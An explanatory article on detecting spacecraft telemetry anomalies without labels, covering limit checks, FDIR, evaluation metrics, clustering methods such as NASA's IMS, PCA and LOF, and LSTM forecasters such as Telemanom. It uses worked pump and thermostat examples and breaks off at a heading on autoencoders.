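# Detecting and Grouping Anomalies in Spacecraft Telemetry Without Labels, and Checking Suggested Remedies Before Crews Act

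## What is spacecraft telemetry, and who watches it?

Spacecraft telemetry is the stream of measurements and status values that a spacecraft radios to Earth so that engineers can judge its condition. A large satellite reports thousands of quantities, such as temperatures, voltages, tank pressures, valve positions and counts of computer restarts. Control centres use software to help watch them, and most of that software compares each value with fixed limits. Newer software learns normal behaviour from past data and flags departures from it. Some systems also group the departures, name a likely cause and suggest a remedy to flight controllers on the ground or astronauts on board.

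### Channels, telecommands and gaps

A telemetry channel is one stream of measurements or status values, such as the temperature of a battery. Each sample in the stream pairs a time with a value. Operations engineers usually call a channel a "parameter", but in machine learning a parameter is a number inside the model. For that reason, *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, a public test of detection methods on European Space Agency (ESA) data by Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, uses "channel".

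On the International Space Station (ISS), a sensor reading passes through three tiers of computers before it reaches anyone (NASA, 2018). A sensor, such as one measuring the pressure inside a cooling loop, connects to a card in a bottom-tier computer. That computer sends the value to a second-tier computer, which runs a whole function such as ventilation or heat rejection. The second-tier computer sends it on to the command and control computer, which transmits it to the ground. Instructions follow the same route in reverse to an effector, a part that moves or switches something. The station has thousands of sensors and effectors, and the most common effector is a circuit breaker that software can open and close.

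A telecommand is an instruction sent to the spacecraft or stored on it for later. Anyone reading telemetry needs to know about telecommands because they change the readings, sometimes sharply. A temperature jump just after a command to switch on a heater is normal, but the same jump without a command may indicate a fault.

The readings below are invented examples for a pump that pushes coolant round a loop. In normal operation, the flow in litres per minute is about one thousandth of the pump speed.

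| Time | Pump speed, rpm (limits 2,000–6,000) | Coolant flow, L/min (limits 2.0–6.5) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10:12 | 3,000 | 3.0 | |
| 08:10:14 | no sample | 3.0 | |
| 08:10:38 | 3,010 | no sample | |
| 08:11:00 | no sample | no sample | Telecommand: raise speed to 5,000 |
| 08:11:05 | 5,000 | 5.0 | |
| until 08:14:40 | no data | no data | No radio contact |
| 08:14:40 | 5,000 | 3.4 | |
| 08:15:02 | 4,990 | 3.3 | |

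The samples arrive at uneven intervals, the two channels do not always report together, and no data arrives for three and a half minutes. Real telemetry is similarly irregular. Sampling rates differ between channels and change over time, and computer resets or faults in ground equipment leave gaps in the data.

Most detection algorithms need evenly spaced data, so someone has to fill the gaps between samples. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ESA paper, recommends laying a regular grid over the data and carrying the last known value forward. On a ten-second grid, the coolant flow values at 08:10:20 and 08:10:30 are both copies of the sample from 08:10:14. This method never produces an impossible value, such as a valve position halfway between "open" and "closed", and it needs no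 data from the future, but a copy looks exactly like a fresh measurement. On three days of one ESA mission, the sampling rate changed rapidly and left small gaps, which many algorithms flagged as anomalies. The annotators decided that nothing was wrong with the spacecraft.

### Limits, rules and onboard protection

The standard way to monitor a channel is to set an upper and a lower limit and raise an alarm when a value crosses either. Engineers add rules for patterns they have seen before or can foresee. Limit checking is simple, fast and easy to explain, and Kotowski and colleagues concede that it works well in surprisingly many situations. But it scales badly as spacecraft grow more complex.

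It also misses the fault in the last two rows of the table. A pump speed of 5,000 rpm and a flow of 3.4 litres per minute are both well inside their limits. That flow would be ordinary at a lower speed, but at 5,000 rpm it should be about 5. Coolant may be leaking, something may be blocking the pipe, or the flow sensor may have failed, but no alarm sounds. A rule such as "speed above 4,500 and flow below 4" could catch the fault, but only if somebody thought of that pair in advance, and a thousand channels make 499,500 pairs. The ESA data contain a real case in which one channel drifted away from a related one for nearly ten hours. Kotowski and colleagues note that the divergence shows up only when one looks at both channels together, over the right stretch of time.

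Some faults need a response before a human can look at the data, so spacecraft carry automatic protection called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation traces the fault to a unit, and recovery switches to a backup or puts the spacecraft into a safe configuration. A common design arranges the responses in levels, with ground controllers as the last. A unit first tries to correct itself. If that fails, the central software switches to the unit's spare. If the central computer has a fault, separate hardware reboots it or hands over to a second computer, and puts the spacecraft into a survival mode.

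FDIR mostly uses simple detection methods. ESA's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* page lists the conventional ones as limit monitoring, trending (following the direction in which a value moves) and transient filtering (ignoring brief spikes). More elaborate techniques, such as Kalman filtering, compare each measurement with a mathematical model's prediction. The draft revision of the European spacecraft operability standard by ECSS (2024), Europe's standards body for space, has separate sections on onboard fault management, monitoring of parameters and functions, and "event action", in which an onboard event triggers a stored response.

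All of this works for failures the designers foresaw. Wu and Vera (2020) observe that unanticipated anomalies can defeat even the most carefully planned fault protection. People then turn to written procedures, which Vera (2025) calls "one failure deep" in *From Space to Street*.

### What counts as an anomaly

Telemetry is nominal when the spacecraft behaves as intended. An anomaly is behaviour that engineers judge to be off-nominal. This takes judgement because plenty of odd-looking data are harmless. A manoeuvre, a calibration or a passage through the Earth's shadow may disturb dozens of channels. Kotowski and colleagues call these rare nominal events. The same computer reset is a rare nominal event if a telecommand caused it and an anomaly if nobody ordered it. ESA's engineers told the team that they could tolerate a false alarm the first time a particular type of rare event occurs, but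 not after that.

An unsupervised detector is software that learns normal behaviour from data in which nobody has marked the anomalies. When the training data are known to contain only normal behaviour, many papers use the term "semi-supervised" instead.

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to real anomalies. Recall is the share of real anomalies that it detects. The true negative rate is the share of nominal time in which it raises no alarm. In a hypothetical year with ten anomalies, a detector raises 40 alarms, of which eight correspond to eight different anomalies and 32 are false. Precision is 8/40, or 20%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. If each false alarm lasts an hour, false alarms take up 32 of about 8,700 nominal hours, which gives a true negative rate of 99.6%. A vendor could accurately report that rate even though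 four in five alarms were false.

The true negative rate is useful against a different trick. A detector that raises one alarm on 1 January and never drops it overlaps all ten anomalies. Counted event by event, it has perfect recall and perfect precision. Kotowski and colleagues close this loophole with a correction from earlier work by Sehili and Zhang:

corrected precision = (true alarms ÷ all alarms) × true negative rate

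The permanent alarm now scores zero. To rank detectors by one number, they combine corrected precision *P* with recall *R* in a weighted average called the F0.5-score:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* ÷ (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The weights favour precision. The invented detector above, with precision near 20% and recall of 80%, scores about 0.23, while one with precision of 80% and recall near 20% would score about 0.50. This weighting matches what ESA's operations engineers wanted, because false alarms take time to resolve and discourage people from using the tool.

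Past failures are too few and too poorly recorded to train software on labelled examples of them. Builders test hardware thoroughly and operators fix what they can, so spacecraft in flight produce few anomalies. The ESA collection covers 25.5 years of operation on three missions and contains 157. Engineers write anomaly reports for other engineers. The reports usually give approximate times and name a small fraction of the affected channels, and they often omit well-known anomalies. The ESA team had to recheck the whole signal, channel by channel, and found events that the engineers had overlooked.

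### The people on the ground

People on the ground monitor the ISS's telemetry. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues note in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that astronauts typically have no access to this data because they aren't expected to monitor it. The crew receives alarms instead. In *Alerts*, Holden (2024) sorts spacecraft alerts into four classes. An emergency means fire, rapid loss of pressure or toxic air. A warning means the crew must act immediately, a caution means they must pay attention but not at once, and an advisory only provides information. Holden adds that too many alerts become a nuisance, and crews then fail to respond.

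Vera counts about 70 flight controllers supporting the crew across three daily shifts, in 22 specialities, and at least 30 more engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, which investigates hardware problems. Together they have roughly 660 years of experience at the console. Other NASA papers give figures of "80+" or "85+" experts, depending on whom they include. The people at a single meeting about one anomaly had 747 years of relevant experience between them, an average of 17 years each, which implies about 44 people.

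Support from mission control proved important in June 2024, when five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. According to Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, the capsule could no longer break off the docking after the third failure, and the pilot could not fully control it after the fourth. Mission control worked out test firings on the spot and recovered four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked.

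Such moments are uncommon but regular. Vera gives NASA's counts. The crewed Apollo flights produced 362 anomalies, 35 of them significant, or about three per mission. Only one of the eleven flights had no significant anomaly, according to Buckland and colleagues. The ISS has had 33 vehicle incidents that needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. It has also had 660 Class 2 alarms, about 29 a year, which call for immediate action by crew or ground to prevent injury, death or damage to the station.

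An alarm can be correct but have an obvious cause and need no diagnosis, and one fault can set off many alarms. The ratio of 29 alarms to 1.7 incidents therefore doesn't show that sixteen alarms in seventeen are false. The incident rate carries over better to other missions, but it was not constant. In the station's early "burn-in" phase, it was three to four a year. A trip to Mars and back, which takes about three years, would have about five urgent incidents at the station's lifetime average rate and nine to twelve at the burn-in rate. A Mars ship would be a new vehicle, which supports the higher figure, but it would also be much smaller than the station, with less to go wrong.

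### What distance does to the arrangement

Wu and Vera note that a radio signal takes 22 minutes to reach Mars at its farthest from Earth. They also judge that mission control matters most in roughly the first hour after an event. At that distance, the crew would wait 44 minutes for an answer even if Houston replied instantly, so the hour allows only one exchange, and a communication blackout can prevent it.

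Even shorter delays cause trouble. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues expect round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds on the coming lunar missions, compared with about 3 on Apollo. They used Apollo transcripts to examine what the longer delays would have done. On Apollo 13, controllers believed a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the normal procedure for saving the navigation data took about 20. They rewrote the steps while reading them out, as three astronauts asked questions and repeated instructions back. Even a lunar delay after each sentence might have made that conversation unworkable.

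The same NASA researchers used cases like this to outline which duties pass to the crew as the delay grows. The times beyond three seconds are estimates, because no crew has yet flown with delays that long.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| about 3 seconds | Piloting | Apollo 11's manual landing |
| 5–10 seconds | Complex tasks without live oversight | Assembly work on a spacewalk |
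| 1–5 minutes | Time-critical decisions | Restarting a critical system after an unexpected shutdown |
| about 10 minutes | Managing the state of the whole vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

Whether the crew or Houston must decide depends not just on distance but on how the communication delay compares with the time to effect, which is the time left before a fault causes harm if nobody acts. Even at Mars, a crew can wait for Houston's help with a slow leak that won't matter until next week, but they have to respond themselves to a cooling failure that will overheat critical electronics within the hour.

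The station had a failure of that kind in 2013. Automatic protection shut down the pump of Cooling Loop A because the coolant was too cold, and around 30 alarms sounded. A flight controller began restarting the loop at once while colleagues worked out which systems to power down. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, and the team suspected a valve. Four shifts of operators and engineers then worked round the clock for 12 days, until astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

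Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours with a crew of four on the way to Mars and a delay of 20 minutes each way. Two astronauts restart the pump, one doing the steps and the other checking them, while the other two sort through the alarms and choose what to switch off. Someone must also test the valve by hand, because ground controllers would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose current state they cannot see, and someone must keep Earth informed. The researchers call the workload overwhelming. In their version, ground controllers still do the planning and the longer analysis, and the crew makes every decision that cannot wait 40 minutes for a reply.

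## How can clusters of past data define normal behaviour?

Clustering methods group similar combinations of readings from times when the spacecraft worked properly, then measure how far each new combination lies from the nearest group. They can catch faults like the one in the invented pump, where speed and flow were each within limits but inconsistent with each other. Engineers don't have to specify in advance that flow should follow speed.

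### Readings as points

The software lists the readings from one moment in a fixed order, which makes them the coordinates of a point. Two channels give a point on a sheet of graph paper and three give a point in a room. Twenty channels give a point in a twenty-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but the usual formula for distance still works:

distance between *a* and *b* = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₂₀ − b₂₀)²]

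Engineers can add computed values to the list, such as how fast a pressure is changing or the gap between a valve's commanded and actual positions. They can also add a few earlier samples, so that the point reflects a short trend.

The units matter a great deal. Iverson's *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* compares a pressure ranging from 0 to 8,000 kilopascals with a temperature ranging from 10 to 50 degrees. In raw numbers, a change of one kilopascal counts as much as a change of one degree, although the kilopascal is 0.0125% of the pressure range and the degree is 2.5% of the temperature range. Expressing each reading as a percentage of its range removes this distortion. Another method subtracts the channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the channel usually varies. This makes a very steady channel very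 sensitive, because even a tiny change equals many standard deviations.

Engineers can also multiply a channel by a weight. They might give more weight to a pressure that must stay constant and less to the surrounding temperature. Iverson advises testing scales and weights on familiar data until the results look reasonable, so an unsupervised detector still depends on human judgement.

### How IMS builds its boxes

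NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) represents normal behaviour as a set of boxes. Each box gives a lowest and a highest value for every channel, and those limits apply together. Iverson, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*, describe how it learns them:

1. IMS takes the next training point and finds the box with the nearest centre.
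2. If that centre is farther away than the *maximum cluster radius*, or if there are no boxes yet, IMS makes a new box around the point. The *initial cluster size* sets the margin on each side as a percentage of the reading.
3. If the centre is close enough, the point joins that box. Where the point sticks out, IMS moves the limit outwards to include it and adds some room, which the *cluster growth percentage* determines.
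4. IMS repeats this until it has used all the training data.

A larger radius gives fewer and bigger boxes, which are quicker to search but more forgiving.

To check a new point, IMS measures the gap between each channel's value and the limits of a box. The gap is zero if the value is inside the limits. The distance to the box is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, and IMS reports the distance to the nearest box. It also reports each channel's gap, which shows how much that channel contributed to the distance.

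Suppose the sensors on the invented pump can read up to 10,000 rpm and 10 litres per minute. Readings of 3,000 rpm and 3.0 litres per minute both become 30 when expressed as percentages of those ranges. Let the maximum radius be 5, the initial margin 5% on each side, and the growth margin 5% of the new reading. Five training points then produce two boxes.

| Order | Speed and flow | Scaled point | What IMS does |
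|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 rpm, 3.0 L/min | (30, 30) | Makes box A, from 28.5 to 31.5 on both channels |
| 2 | 5,000 rpm, 5.0 L/min | (50, 50) | Makes box B, from 47.5 to 52.5 on both channels, because A's centre is 28.3 away |
| 3 | 3,200 rpm, 3.2 L/min | (32, 32) | Adds the point to A, whose centre is 2.8 away, and raises A's upper limits to 33.6 |
| 4 | 5,200 rpm, 5.1 L/min | (52, 51) | Changes nothing, because the point is inside B |
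| 5 | 3,000 rpm, 3.1 L/min | (30, 31) | Changes nothing, because the point is inside A |

The test point is the faulty reading of 5,000 rpm and 3.4 litres per minute, or (50, 34). Its speed is within box B's range, but its flow is 13.5 below B's lower limit, so the distance to B is 13.5. Box A is 16.4 away. IMS reports 13.5 and attributes all of it to flow.

That attribution helps, but it can't diagnose the fault, because a leak and a broken flow sensor would give the same result. It also depends on which box is nearest. If the pump ran at 4,500 rpm with the same poor flow, box A would be nearer, and IMS would attribute nearly all of the distance to speed.

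Boxes also have corners that contain no training data. At 5,200 rpm and 4.8 litres per minute, the flow is 8% too low, but the point is inside box B, so it scores zero.

The order of the training data also matters, so two teams with identical data can build different monitors. With the same settings as before, if IMS reads the points (30, 30), (33, 33) and (36, 36) in rising order, the first two share a box that runs from 28.5 to about 34.7 on both channels. A later reading of 3,400 rpm and 2.9 litres per minute falls inside that box and scores zero, although the flow is 15% too low. If IMS reads the points in falling order, the upper two share a box instead, and the same reading scores about 2.4. Iverson and colleagues consider this dependence on order an advantage, because readings taken close together in time tend to share a box, which may help to separate different operations.

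When a channel drops out, IMS ignores that channel's limits and uses the remaining channels. This causes no extra false alarms, because removing a gap from the sum cannot increase the distance. But it can hide a fault, such as the faulty pump's if the flow sensor drops out.

### What IMS found on the Shuttle and the station

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch and breached its heat protection. Mission controllers noticed the first sign in the telemetry only at re-entry, when a brake line in the left landing gear warmed slightly.

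*Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* describes how Iverson ran the launch data through an early version of IMS after the accident. He used four temperature sensors in each wing and trained a separate set of boxes for each wing on data from ten earlier Columbia flights. Because the weather differed between launches, he expressed three of the temperatures relative to the fourth. On the last flight, both wings scored low until shortly after the foam strike. The left wing's score then rose well past the caution level, to nearly three times the right wing's score, which stayed below that level.

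The right wing is a good comparison because it went through the same launch with matching sensors. But Iverson knew which wing had been hit, and when, before he started. The left wing's training data also produced 1,212 boxes against 840 for the right, and he suggests that its readings may fluctuate more on healthy flights. The paper doesn't report how often one wing deviates this much more than the other on a healthy launch, which readers would need to know to judge how unusual the result was. Even with a live alarm, controllers would have learned only that the left wing's temperatures were odd, and someone would still have had to suspect a hole and look for it.

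The gyroscope result has a similar weakness. The ISS controls its orientation with four large gyroscopes, one of which failed in June 2002. The news item *Station gyro fails* (2002) reported little advance warning. Iverson later trained IMS on a month of normal data from before the failure and found that its score rose more than 14 hours ahead, mainly because of vibration. NASA's *Inductive System Monitors Tasks* (2008) puts the lead at nearly 15 hours. The telemetry therefore contained a warning, but this result does not show how many false alarms IMS would have raised over a year of healthy operation.

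A third case shows both an early detection and a false alarm. In January 2007, a bubble of ammonia gas grew in one of the station's cooling loops, and controllers noticed it on 9 January. In the archived data, IMS detected the first signs late on 2 January. It also produced a large spike on 6 January, when controllers had only changed some temperature settings by telecommand.

IMS has also worked on new data. After the loss of Columbia, NASA fitted 132 vibration sensors along the Shuttle's wings to detect impacts. On one launch of the Shuttle Atlantis, engineers who inspected the graphs listed 31 possible impacts. IMS flagged 334 events, including 26 of those 31 and all six that the engineers considered critical. Measured against the engineers' list, recall was 84% and precision about 8%. Most of the extra events were vibrations that shook the whole vehicle, which the team later found a way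 to filter out automatically. The list was also an imperfect standard, because on several launches the software found weaker signals that people had overlooked. All the possible impacts turned out to be harmless.

In 2011, Iverson and colleagues ran IMS in a prototype space habitat in the Arizona desert. Within the first day, it detected a data network failure that the operators hadn't noticed until they were told of the result. This is a single case, but nobody knew about the failure beforehand.

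By then, IMS was in use in mission control. NASA certified four applications for the station's attitude control console, one for each gyroscope. According to NASA, a general version that can monitor any set of channels then passed acceptance testing at Johnson Space Center, along with 15 more applications. These covered the external cooling system and the rate gyros, which measure how fast the station turns. Flight controllers had asked for the rate gyro application after the software found signs of wear in archived data from several months before a unit left service. Iverson and colleagues write that the cooling applications were certified in June 2009 and had run continuously since installation. Certification allowed the software onto the consoles, but it does not measure precision or recall, and their account of the station work includes no count of true and false alarms.

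### Neighbours, density and random cuts

A detector can also skip the boxes and compare each new point directly with past ones. The simplest version finds the *k* nearest past points and averages their distances:

score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ *k*

NASA's Orca program does this. EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, uses a nearest-neighbour method on the Sentinel-3 satellites. Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, describe each channel's behaviour over one orbit by four numbers: minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation. In one case, a channel's average dropped while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The drop showed up clearly in the nearest-neighbour distances, though limits can hardly catch such a change. Because this version examines each channel separately, it would miss the faulty pump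 if speed and flow each stayed within their own past patterns.

Plain distance also struggles when some modes are much steadier than others. Suppose that points in a steady mode lie 0.1 apart and points in a restless mode lie 5 apart. A point at distance 1 from the steady group is strange, yet it has closer neighbours than any healthy point in the restless group. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

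reach(*a*, *b*) = distance from *a* to *b*, or from *b* to its own *k*-th neighbour, whichever is larger

density(*a*) = 1 ÷ average reach from *a* to its *k* neighbours

LOF(*a*) = average density of *a*'s neighbours ÷ density(*a*)

A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours. The strange point above would score around 10. But a faulty reading at a distance of 6 from the restless group would score only slightly above 1, so LOF would miss it. Both methods also miss a fault that has occurred so often in the training data that new occurrences lie close to earlier ones.

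An isolation forest, a method that Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008, measures no distances. The software takes a random sample of past points, picks a channel at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that channel's lowest and highest readings. It keeps cutting each part in the same way until every point is alone or it reaches a set number of cuts. It builds many such trees and counts how many cuts it takes, on average, to separate a given point. Unusual points need few:

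score = 2^(−*h* ÷ *c*)

Here *h* is the point's average number of cuts and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores 0.76. The method is fast, but it can miss a fault that involves only two of many channels. With a thousand channels, only about one cut in 500 would fall on pump speed or coolant flow.

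### Directions, modes and probabilities

Related channels move together, so telemetry from a healthy spacecraft usually fills only a small part of the available space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which past data vary most and keeps the first few. It then rebuilds each new point from those directions alone:

rebuilt point = *m* + *W* *W*ᵀ (*x* − *m*)

In this formula, *x* is the new point, *m* is the average of the training data, and the columns of *W* are the chosen directions. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the point and its rebuilt version. The pump needs only one direction, the diagonal along which scaled speed and flow are equal. The faulty point (50, 34) is rebuilt as (42, 42), a distance of 11.3 away. The error is the same size on both channels, whereas IMS attributed the fault to flow alone.

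PCA misses faults that keep the usual relationship. If a pump raced to 9,000 rpm and delivered 9 litres per minute, the rebuilding error would be zero. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance does cover that case:

distance = √[(*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)]

*S* records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together, so a departure counts for more in a direction where past data varied little. Katsube and Sahara (2024), in *Telemetry Monitoring System with Features Explaining Anomalies Based on Mahalanobis Distance*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the Japanese satellite Suzaku. They summarised each day of telemetry by the average, repeat period and distribution of each channel, so that the result would show which channel had changed and how. Because each summary covered a whole day, the score took 8 to 14 hours to cross the threshold when they inserted artificial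 faults into real data. The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal data form a single cloud around one average. If a unit has two normal states, a faulty reading halfway between them can score as perfectly typical.

For equipment with several states, *k*-means can model each operating mode as a cluster. The software places *k* centres among the training points, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The distance from a new point to the nearest centre is its anomaly score. This works poorly if some modes are much more spread out than others, because a distance that is normal in a wide cluster may be abnormal in a tight one. A more basic weakness is that *k*-means ignores time. If a heater switches itself off when it should be on, its readings may match the "off" mode and score near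 zero.

Combining methods can cover some of these gaps. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, combined PCA, *k*-means and LOF on an ESA mission whose data fell into distinct clusters. They first used PCA to reduce the dimensions while keeping 95% of the variation, then *k*-means to find the modes. The final score weighted LOF at 0.7 and distance to the nearest cluster centre at 0.3. In their early experiments, a local-density detector performed poorly on its own.

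In 2017, Takehisa Yairi and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and the Japanese space agency JAXA published a method that replaces distances with probabilities. Each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud with its own principal directions, and a point can belong partly to several clusters. Pilastre, Boussouf and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Mixed Telemetry Data*, give the formula for continuous readings such as temperatures:

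p(*x*) = sum over all clusters *g* of π_g × N(*x*; m_g, W_g W_gᵀ + σ_g² I)

N is the bell-shaped distribution, π_g is the cluster's share of the data, m_g is its centre, W_g contains its main directions, and σ_g² allows for leftover noise. For status values such as "on" and "off", each cluster has a table of probabilities instead. The anomaly score is −ln p, so unlikely combinations score high. Handling both kinds of channel is an advantage because a unit's status often determines which temperatures are normal.

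Pilastre and colleagues tested the method on ten channels. It detected 67% of the anomalous stretches and raised false alarms on 25% of the normal ones. It missed a status value that lasted for an abnormal time and an odd pattern in a single continuous channel. The researchers explain that such faults are visible only over a longer stretch, but the method examines one instant at a time. It also responded weakly when a channel's values were abnormal for a unit's on/off state. Their version multiplies the probabilities of the continuous and status values as if they were independent, which may explain the weak response.

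### Faults in the training data and new kinds of normal

IMS treats everything in its training data as normal. If the archive contains a fault, IMS builds a box around it, and the same fault scores zero when it returns. Iverson therefore ran Orca over the gyroscope archive first and removed the records that stood out, most of which came from corrupted data or minor anomalies. This cleaning may miss a fault that lasted for weeks, because the fault leaves thousands of similar records that are close neighbours of one another. It may also delete the records of a rare manoeuvre because they are unusual, which would cause a false alarm the next time the manoeuvre happens.

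Detectors usually need retraining because spacecraft age. Trollope and colleagues show a temperature on Sentinel-3 that has risen slowly for years as the satellite's reflective surfaces wear. A detector trained on the first year or two would flag most warm seasons afterwards. Operators can retrain it automatically and risk including a real fault in the data that defines normal behaviour, retrain it by hand, which takes time they do not have, or leave such channels out. Alcarria and colleagues retrain every month on the previous month's data, after filtering out extreme values. A fault that develops slowly enough could still go undetected, because each month's data would look much like the last.

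A loose temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A shows how this can go wrong. It began giving wrong readings in November 2020, and the problem became obvious on 16 May 2022. When the EUMETSAT team ran their detector over the data, it flagged the change from the start, but Trollope and colleagues doubt that the early detection would have helped. The readings soon returned to familiar values, so engineers would probably have blamed an oversensitive tool or ordinary ageing and added the odd readings to the training data. The detector would then not have flagged similar readings when they came back.

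Katsube and Sahara avoid that mistake by leaving out any data their system has flagged when they update what it treats as normal. But a harmless, permanent change may then keep triggering alarms, because the system never learns it.

New operating modes cause a similar problem. If the invented pump ran at 4,500 rpm with a healthy flow of 4.5 litres per minute, its readings would fall outside both boxes only because it had never run at that speed before. The same thing happened with Ares I-X, a test rocket that NASA launched in 2009. No data from the new rocket existed, so Iverson and colleagues trained IMS on similar Shuttle equipment. The monitored systems had no failures, and everything IMS flagged reflected differences between the two vehicles.

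If the modes are known in advance, engineers can build a separate model for each. For the Shuttle's hydrogen fuelling system, Iverson and colleagues divided the process into as many as eight phases and built 40 sets of boxes, and another program switched between them as fuelling progressed. Switching by mode can still cause errors around a mode change. When one of Sentinel-3's cameras goes into standby, its fine temperature control turns off, and the temperatures take a long time to settle after the camera's reported mode returns to normal. EUMETSAT's engineers therefore enter the start and end of such operations in a schedule, and the detector ignores the affected channels until the recovery is over. If a real fault begins in one of those channels during that time, it goes unreported until the detector resumes.

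## How do neural networks learn normal behaviour?

Most clustering methods treat each moment separately, so they can miss an ordinary reading that comes at the wrong time. Neural networks can learn the normal order of readings. A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the formula's output on past data is close to the desired output.

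Most detectors use one of two designs. A forecaster predicts the next reading from earlier ones and measures the prediction error. A reconstructor compresses a stretch of readings into a few numbers, rebuilds the stretch from them and measures the difference. Neither design needs labelled anomalies, because the desired output is the telemetry itself.

### One temperature trace through both designs

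Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22, and a sensor reports the temperature every five minutes. In a normal cycle, the readings are 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 21, 20, 19, and then they repeat. If the heater starts switching off at 20 degrees instead, the readings become 18, 19, 20, 19, 18, 19, 20, 19, each of which is still a normal temperature.

The forecaster's error is the gap between the actual reading *y* and the forecast *ŷ*:

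*e*(*t*) = |*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)|

After a rise from 19 to 20, a forecaster trained on normal cycles predicts 21. The actual reading is 19, so the error is 2.

The reconstructor takes all eight readings at once. Suppose it keeps only their average and the size of the swing, and rebuilds the cycle by stretching or shrinking the normal shape around that average. Its error is the average squared difference between the readings *x* and their rebuilt versions *x̂*:

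error = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*₈ − *x̂*₈)²] ÷ 8

The network rebuilds a normal cycle perfectly. The faulty cycle has two small humps instead of a single large hump, and the network's closest match to it is a flat line at 19 degrees.

| Reading | Actual | Forecast | Forecast error | Rebuilt | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
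| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 21 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 6 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 8 | 19 | 21 | 2 | 19 | 0 |

The reconstruction error for the whole cycle is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. It shows that the cycle is unusual but not when it went wrong, because the difference is zero at readings 4 and 8, where the temperature turned too early. The forecast error is largest at those two readings.

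### Telemanom, a forecaster

The best-known forecaster for spacecraft is Telemanom, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, tested it on data from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and from the Mars rover Curiosity. Telemanom uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers, their memory, from each step to the next. In an LSTM, learned weights control how much of the old memory the network keeps at each step and how much of the new reading it adds, so a reading from hours ago can still affect the forecast.

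Each channel has its own network, which works as follows:

1. The network reads the last 250 time steps. Each step contains the channel's value and a set of markers for commands.
2. Two layers of 80 units each turn this history into a forecast of the channel's next value.
3. Telemanom calculates the error when the actual value arrives.
4. It smooths the errors with a running average that gives recent errors more weight.
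5. A separate procedure sets a threshold from recent errors and discards weak detections.

The smoothing in step 4 has this form:

*s*(*t*) = *α* × *e*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) × *s*(*t* − 1)

If *α* is 0.5, smoothing turns a single error of 2 into 1, and four errors of 2 in a row into 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Hundman and colleagues smooth the errors because networks rarely predict abrupt changes exactly, even normal ones, and the resulting error spikes would cause false alarms. The thermostat fault also produces isolated spikes, so smoothing would weaken its signal too.

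They gave each channel its own network because LSTMs forecast poorly when they have to predict many channels at once. Separate networks also let an engineer trace an alarm to a channel. But Kotowski and colleagues report that one network can take hours or days to train on ESA's much larger data, so training networks for tens of channels could occupy a single computer for months. Their version, Telemanom-ESA, forecasts many channels with one network.

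The average forecast error was 5.5% for the SMAP satellite, whose work is routine, and 6.8% for the Curiosity rover, which did some things that were not in its training data. That data usually covered just two days. In October 2017, SMAP's engineers began a pilot covering more than 700 channels. The pilot found several confirmed anomalies, but Hundman and colleagues call the rate of false alarms a major obstacle to wider use.

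Telemanom's alarms can also come too early. On six channels of one ESA mission, only about 14% of its correct detections began after the event's annotated start. Kotowski and colleagues attribute the early alarms to the forecasting design and say that smoothing makes the problem much worse. ESA's engineers said that operators may treat an early alarm as false if they cannot soon confirm that anything is wrong.

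### Autoencoders and DC-VAE, the reconstructors

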